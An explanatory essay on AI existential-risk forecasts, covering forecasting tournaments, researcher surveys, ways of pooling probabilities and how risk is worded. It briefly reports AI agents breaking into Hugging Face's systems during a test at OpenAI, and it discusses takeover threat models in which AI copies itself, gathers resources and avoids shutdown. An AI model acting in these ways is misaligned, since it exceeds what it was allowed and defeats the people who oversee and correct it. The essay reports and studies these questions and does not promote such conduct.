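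Dates for what AI systems will be able to do are one kind of claim that AI forecasters make often enough to form a reputation. Several of these dates come soon. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expected that forecast to be clearly false by the middle of the year. Sceptics have made dated predictions too. One predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and that "nothing particularly scary" would have happened. After the break-in at Hugging Face, his readers can already argue about whether the second prediction has held.

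## What listeners infer from disagreement among experts

A listener who can't check the argument about superintelligence, and who finds the forecasters' record on dates inconclusive, may ask what other specialists think. She will find support for almost any view. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates. Researchers usually use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, or any collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover.

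People who have worked at the leading laboratories also disagree, and their estimates carry different conditions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% but gave no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

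A journalist who pairs Yampolskiy with LeCun makes the dispute look like a choice between certain doom and no danger. Most experts hold neither view, and several studies have measured what they believe.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or extinction risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would close within a few years. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 couldn't be scored in time, so for those questions it rewarded people who predicted the other participants' forecasts well or wrote persuasive arguments.

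The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3% (a figure also given in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*), while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. People often confuse these AI figures with the totals. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled 6% and 1% as the AI figures in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

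Months of paid argument changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments among mostly anonymous teammates who could take a week to reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

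By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three were benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across the four measures, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

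Dividing one average by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one observation than to four.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the closed questions. The experts were too hopeful about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and they were right about that.

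The institute found no correlation between how accurate forecasters were and how much they worried about the long term. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same views on extinction as the least accurate quarter. A sceptic therefore can't use these results to argue that good forecasters have looked into AI risk and found it small. Nor does the gold medal show that the worried experts are right about extinction.

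### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with much more time and 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk or related subjects. The concerned group had 11 experts whom effective altruists had recommended. Some of them worked at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

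The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked both groups which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But the groups expected that resolving a question like this would close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went some way towards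 meeting this condition, but breaking into another company's systems does not demonstrate all three abilities.

Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave a chance of around 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

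The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very severe harm, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Of the five doubts a sceptic may have, theirs was mostly about the date. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics were also more suspicious of long chains of theoretical argument.

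### Later surveys, and why they don't contradict one another

The most recent expert forecasts, from May and June 2026, come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity under two scenarios: slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores those in between, would get about 6% by 2100.

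Much of the disagreement about risk could therefore be disagreement about speed. But speed cannot explain Hubinger's figure. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, while Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance of extinction, a worse outcome, by 2036. On this evidence, his forecast is well above the typical expert's.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers put the chance at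 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

These figures are high, but the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and it sets no deadline. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. The group thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share giving at least 10% in the 2023 round ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers take the possibility seriously.

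A team at University College London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2024, it asked over 4,000 AI researchers which one thing about AI most worried them, and only 3% named existential risk. The team's own article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9% saw more risks than benefits.

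The subtitle goes further than the question can support. A researcher could give AI a 10% chance of eventually causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 95% chance of making fraud and disinformation much worse within five years. She would count towards AI Impacts' 51%, but if the UCL team asked for her one main worry, she might well say disinformation. AI Impacts' respondents showed this pattern in the 2024 round, when 83% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The answers to UCL's question were also widely scattered. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* gives the most common worry as malicious use, at just 11%.

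AI Impacts claims that its methods are better than UCL's. Its *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey and 4% for UCL's. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, and neither rate is high. But even if both samples were perfect, both results could be true.

A broad definition of disaster can raise the estimates even more. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, but the study counted any loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

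| Study | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Follow-up, 2023 | concerned group; sceptical group | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | published AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 10% |
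| Study of 24 risks, late 2025 | AI experts | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2030 | over 10% for 18 of the risks |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

None of the figures in the table is for extinction within ten years. The tournament also asked about earlier dates, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes most of the existential-risk forecasts for 2030, then about eight years away, as very low. LEAP's figures for 2030 are more recent but are for a lesser disaster.

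### The reasons on each side

Hinton worries, first, because thousands of copies of one AI system can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people cannot do. He also knows of few cases, such as a baby and its mother, in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Finally, he expects a system with almost any goal to find that more control over its surroundings helps it succeed. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

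Bengio is most concerned about systems that plan and act for themselves. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), which discusses expert disagreement, he argued that governments should prepare for bad outcomes as well as good ones because nobody can show that future systems will be safe. Both men co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

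Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of disaster, because they think training cannot reliably determine a system's goals. They mainly compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring, yet humans invented contraception. They also expect people to get only one attempt, since a misaligned superintelligence would stop its makers from trying again. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a system, look inside it and retrain it many times before it becomes dangerous. Whether that helps depends on whether the system's behaviour in tests shows what it will do once it is powerful enough to ignore its makers.

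LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He thinks people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers can build machines whose objectives and safeguards keep them obedient. He compares worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1925, before anyone had built one. He also thinks the short timelines are wrong because language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

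Marcus agrees with him about language models but is much more worried about AI. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that systems don't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems, and that unreliable ones with wide access to the world are already dangerous. A newspaper that lists him among the sceptics should explain that he doubts the technology's abilities and wants governments to regulate it.

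Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a detailed case against the extinction forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. They expect adoption to take decades because new methods have to become products and organisations have to learn to use them, which is especially slow in settings such as hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm. They also think society can control AI without relying on it to have good goals, through audits, monitoring and limits on what it can access. They regard extinction by misaligned AI as a speculative risk and oppose policies that only make sense if it is real. Restricting AI to a few companies, for example, would they argue concentrate power and could leave everyone else less able to cope with failures.

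Their argument is strong against forecasts that assume a new ability changes the world overnight. It is less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test at OpenAI, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting a product. If AI systems begin to do most of the research at such companies, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will not hold them back.

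For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at AI laboratories were. The laboratory researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected dramatic progress.

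### Whether sceptics know less

Some worried people think experts are sceptical because they haven't studied the problem. Field's survey of 111 AI professionals gives this some support. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well. (Field writes in the paper's summary that only 21% had heard of it, but the paper's results don't support that.) Of those who said they were familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

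Some of the other correlations were weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample was small, about 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. It's also unclear which causes which. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, just as people who believe in astrology have more reason to learn its vocabulary. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about machine learning.

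Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed people's views. A five-minute reading is a poor test, but the follow-up to the tournament was a much better one. The sceptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours of study, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain their position.

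Attending a public event on AI risk seems to affect newcomers differently from specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that an argument can impress newcomers without impressing people who have heard it before.

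### From disagreement to a decision

Disagreement among experts doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam above a town. One puts the chance that it will burst this century at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Residents who don't know which engineer is right would be foolish to conclude that the dam is safe. They would need to be confident in the lower figure, and the other engineer's report is a reason to be less confident in it. Even 0.12% is about one chance in 830, and many of the sceptics in the follow-up regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

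The disagreement does suggest that the case for a 20% risk is not decisive, since a decisive case should have persuaded more of the careful people who studied it. A commenter on the institute's results made this point, adding that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and that the concerned group had more to gain from thinking its work was vital. These are fair reasons for a listener to put the risk well below 20%, but weaker reasons to go all the way to 0.12%. The superforecasters' record comes from short-range questions, and they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal that it won three years later.

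One way to use both estimates is to combine them. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Statisticians often average the odds instead. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, because 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

Odds of 0.017 are a probability of about 1.7%. The two methods thus differ by a factor of six on the same evidence.

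The plain average is right for a listener who thinks that one group has the correct figure and that each group is equally likely to be the one. For her, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are estimating the same risk from partial evidence, and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a method of this second kind beat the plain average on questions about world politics.

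Both methods can go wrong. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the plain average would still be 10%, despite their greater confidence. The geometric mean would fall to 0.05%, and a single expert who said exactly zero would bring it to zero whatever the others said. The result also depends on whom the organisers invite. The institute picked 11 people from each side because they disagreed, so their midpoint doesn't represent the profession's view.

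A listener can also give the sceptics more weight. If she is 90% sure they are right, the plain average falls to 2.1% and the geometric version to 0.2%. She has to be more than 95% sure of them to get the plain average below 1%. These figures cover the period to 2100. If the risk were the same in every decade from 2023, the pooled figures of 10% and 1.7% would come to 1.4% and 0.2% per decade. Neither supports Hubinger's 10% within ten years unless most of the danger falls in the near future.

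Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk to humanity was above 50%, but that he quoted 10 to 20% to take account of people who thought it was lower. His published figure is therefore already a compromise, and anyone who averages it with LeCun's counts the sceptics twice.

### How audiences explain disputes

When experts disagree, lay people usually look for a reason rather than average the forecasts. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans to explain disputes about 56 forecasts from seven fields. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to think the experts were incompetent. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. People with more education, and those who scored higher on reasoning tests, were the most likely to say the subject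 itself was complex or random.

Incompetence seems a poor explanation of the AI dispute, because the two groups in the follow-up understood each other well. Blaming bias requires evidence about particular speakers and their interests. Complexity fits the institute's findings that the groups started from different assumptions about how the world changes and could name no event before 2030 that would bring their views close together. But a listener who decides that the subject is too complex to predict may stop thinking about it, which would repeat the mistake about the dam.

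Other listeners may now ask a chatbot, and will get an impression of agreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the 2026 study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating what people have written. A person who gets 10% from each of five chatbots has therefore learned little more than she would from one.

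### What an honest consensus message could say

Climate campaigners have tried to deal with apparent disagreement by telling people how much scientists agree. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden et al., 2015) tested this on 1,104 Americans. Some read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening, and their estimates of the consensus rose substantially. The paper argued that this made people more convinced and more worried, and so more willing to support action. Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017) and objected that people who had read the message didn't differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

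A much larger experiment supports part of each position. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people to test two messages about that consensus. The first corrected people's estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation, a sizeable effect. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 of a standard deviation and worry by about 0.05, though the change in worry could have been chance. It had no direct effect on support for public action. The second message added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better.

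Even a true claim of near-unanimity mostly changes what people think scientists believe. On AI extinction, nobody could truthfully claim close to 97% agreement among experts, and a smaller majority might be less persuasive. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for such policy.

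The closest thing to a consensus message on AI is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take the warning seriously because so many leading experts signed it, many of them independent of the industry.

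The statement is a good argument against the view that only cranks worry about extinction. But it contains no probability or date, so anyone who cites it as evidence that experts expect AI to kill everyone within ten years is adding both. A person who thought the risk was 1% by 2100 could sign it, and so could Soares. The list of signatories also doesn't show how many people would have refused to sign. LeCun is not on it.

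AI Impacts' latest survey at least gives a percentage of a known sample. A campaigner could honestly write that about half of the roughly 1,500 AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, with no date given, but should add that most of the people invited didn't reply. An opponent could just as honestly write that the other half put the chance below 10%. The result shows that the worry is common among researchers, but it isn't a consensus.

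Researchers agree more about what to study. In the same survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, and in Field's much smaller one, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But AI Impacts' respondents were split on which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The survey would support a campaign message that most AI researchers want more work on safety, but not one that most want AI development to slow down.

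## How forecasters express confidence

A researcher who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone can give that number, say that AI "could" kill everyone, or describe the extinction in detail without giving odds. When specialists disagree and a listener can't check their reasoning, she has to judge them partly by how they word their forecasts.

### Probability, certainty and tone

Calling a forecaster "confident" may mean that she thinks an event is very likely, that she is sure of her probability and would hardly change it, or only that she speaks firmly. A casino manager will say without hesitation that a roulette ball lands on any given number about once in 37 spins. He is right to be sure of that probability, even though it is low. Someone who mumbles that a friend's restaurant will probably last the year thinks it is likely to survive but might abandon that estimate at the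 first objection.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to distinguish a probability from the certainty behind it. Suppose you have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. One in three of the faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess at the probability of rolling one. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

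Lohn suggests that AI experts divide their judgment the same way, into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. An expert who assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part gives catastrophe a probability of C / (C + N).

| Case | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
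|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |

Both experts would tell a journalist 25%. The two answers arguably deserve the same weight in a decision that a government must make today and can never revisit. The difference between the experts matters a great deal when a government is deciding whether to fund more research, because the second expert still has nearly everything to learn and might end up close to 0% or 100%.

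A single average can also hide a lopsided spread of possibilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put his best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but preferred to show the whole distribution, because his uncertainty about the steps ran over several factors of ten. Consider a forecaster who gives a 90% chance that AI is easy to control, with a risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is very hard, with a risk of 99%. Her average is

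0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 99% ≈ 10%

Although she would say "10%", she thinks the true danger is almost certainly either far smaller or far greater than that.

Tone can vary independently of both. In a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, the economist Tim Harford wondered why Hubinger's post had drawn such a strong reaction when AI insiders had said similar things for years. His two guesses were the post's timing, so soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark".

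### What three statements tell a listener

In the sentence "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", the words "really do earnestly" express sincerity, but "could" means only that the event is possible. A listener can tell that the speaker puts the chance above zero, but not whether he means one in a thousand or one in two, or by what date.

Intelligence agencies have long known that people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

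"More than 10% within the next decade" is much more informative. It gives a minimum and a deadline, and a listener can compare it with other people's figures. But it leaves out the maximum, the evidence and how easily Hubinger would change his mind. The deadline is also easy to misreport. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had put the chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup at more than 10%. That combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's role and deadline, as the Los Angeles Times summary had. A forecast with a number can still be misquoted, but the mistake can be proved.

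The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accurately conveys how sure they are about what follows if somebody builds superintelligence. But "everyone dies" is phrased as a plain fact, so someone who misses the "if" will think they put the overall probability of extinction near 100%, when Soares commits himself only to more than 50%.

### The case against giving a number

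In his September post, Gold argued that when Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a percentage, most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms during the Covid pandemic, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable evidence. Gold also noted that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that Coxon's career is short. That is a weak argument against the number itself, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and gives a similar one.

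Gold would accept warnings that explained how things could go wrong without giving a probability. He also endorsed *The Contagion of Fear*, a post by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill that says it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear about AI. Deleting "more than 10%" from Hubinger's post would address much of Gold's complaint but not Cantrill's, because the remaining claim, that AI could kill all humans, would frighten people just as much.

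Harford questions what P(doom) estimates are for. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and Harford agreed with the second part. He suspects that people exchange these estimates to avoid serious conversations about regulation, jobs, misinformation and preventing extinction. Even an accurate estimate may not help much. To illustrate this, Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops.

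The most thorough critique is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to AI extinction has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has such a theory of how companies and governments will handle superintelligence. That leaves the third, personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

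A listener might still trust the judgment of someone with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In tournaments that score forecasts by squared error, giving a probability q to an event whose true probability is p costs, on average,

(q − p)²

more than the best possible forecast. Someone who calls a one-in-a-million danger 1% overstates it ten thousand times, yet loses only about 0.0001 points. Someone who calls an even chance 60% loses 0.01, a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one of them never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better one would come out ahead, organisers would have to score about a trillion forecasts.

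That is a serious difficulty for anyone choosing between 1% and one in a million, but less so for Hubinger's figure. A few dozen scored forecasts would be enough to identify someone who regularly gave 10% to events with a real chance of one in a thousand. However, no score can show whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to forecasting extinction.

A reader of the essay raised a further problem, that officials can't tell from P(doom) alone how much of the danger a new policy could remove. For an asteroid, they can compare the well-defined chance of impact if nobody intervenes with the chance after an attempt to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

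Audiences may also misjudge what a number means. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only at a figure about a thousand times lower. Some published figures are also far more precise than their basis allows. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised an estimate that had been 3.38% a year earlier, mostly, he said, because he gave his own reasoning more weight. Even if the decimals are tongue in cheek, an estimate that can grow fivefold in a year for that reason is not accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

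Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they support numerical forecasts on other subjects. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

### The case for giving one

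The main argument for using numbers is that they reveal disagreements that words can hide. Kent's colleagues discovered that they disagreed only when he asked them for odds. If the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament had both called extinction from AI "unlikely", nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has studied how readers understand phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that readers' interpretations varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even when they could consult the definitions. Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC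 probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

If readers treat statements about AI the same way, "very unlikely" will make a sceptic's 0.1% sound larger than intended and "very likely" will make a firm believer's 95% sound smaller, so the two sides will seem closer than they are. Verbal scales also lose information even if everyone understands the words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to the few categories that these scales provide, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the result supports precision where forecasters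 have real skill, but it doesn't justify putting the risk of AI extinction at a figure as precise as 17.42%.

People who reject numerical forecasts tend to have an estimate anyway. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts. In her book *Prophecy*, she takes the huge range of AI forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". Yet in the same passage she judges that the superforecasters' 0.38% is probably closer to the truth. That is a reasonable opinion, and it would have been hard for her to express it as clearly without their figure.

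Decisions also depend on some estimate, even if nobody states it. A researcher whom Marcus quoted on his blog argued that a P(doom) matters only in relation to a specific decision, and that the first step is to find the threshold at which the decision would change. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction, and a government would adopt it for any reduction of more than half a percentage point. The government then needs to know only whether the risk is above 1%. Hubinger and Soares would both support the measure, although one says more than 10% and the other more than 50%, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would oppose it. Many official frameworks already contain thresholds, and IDM notes that they often class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make countermeasures compulsory.

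Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on the harm of extinction multiplied by its probability, because extinction is so bad that even a tiny probability can justify almost any measure. They also argue that a democratic government owes its citizens reasons they could accept, especially before it restricts what they may do. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

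A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle about who must produce the evidence, but it doesn't make the size of the risk any less uncertain. A government that refuses the measure in the example is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if no official states that estimate.

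Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute offers a more modest defence in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and central banks follow how the answers change. Regular surveys about extinction would similarly show how beliefs shift as AI develops. The surveys would be useful even if every figure were wrong, provided people read the figures as a record of opinion.

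### Forecasting smaller disasters

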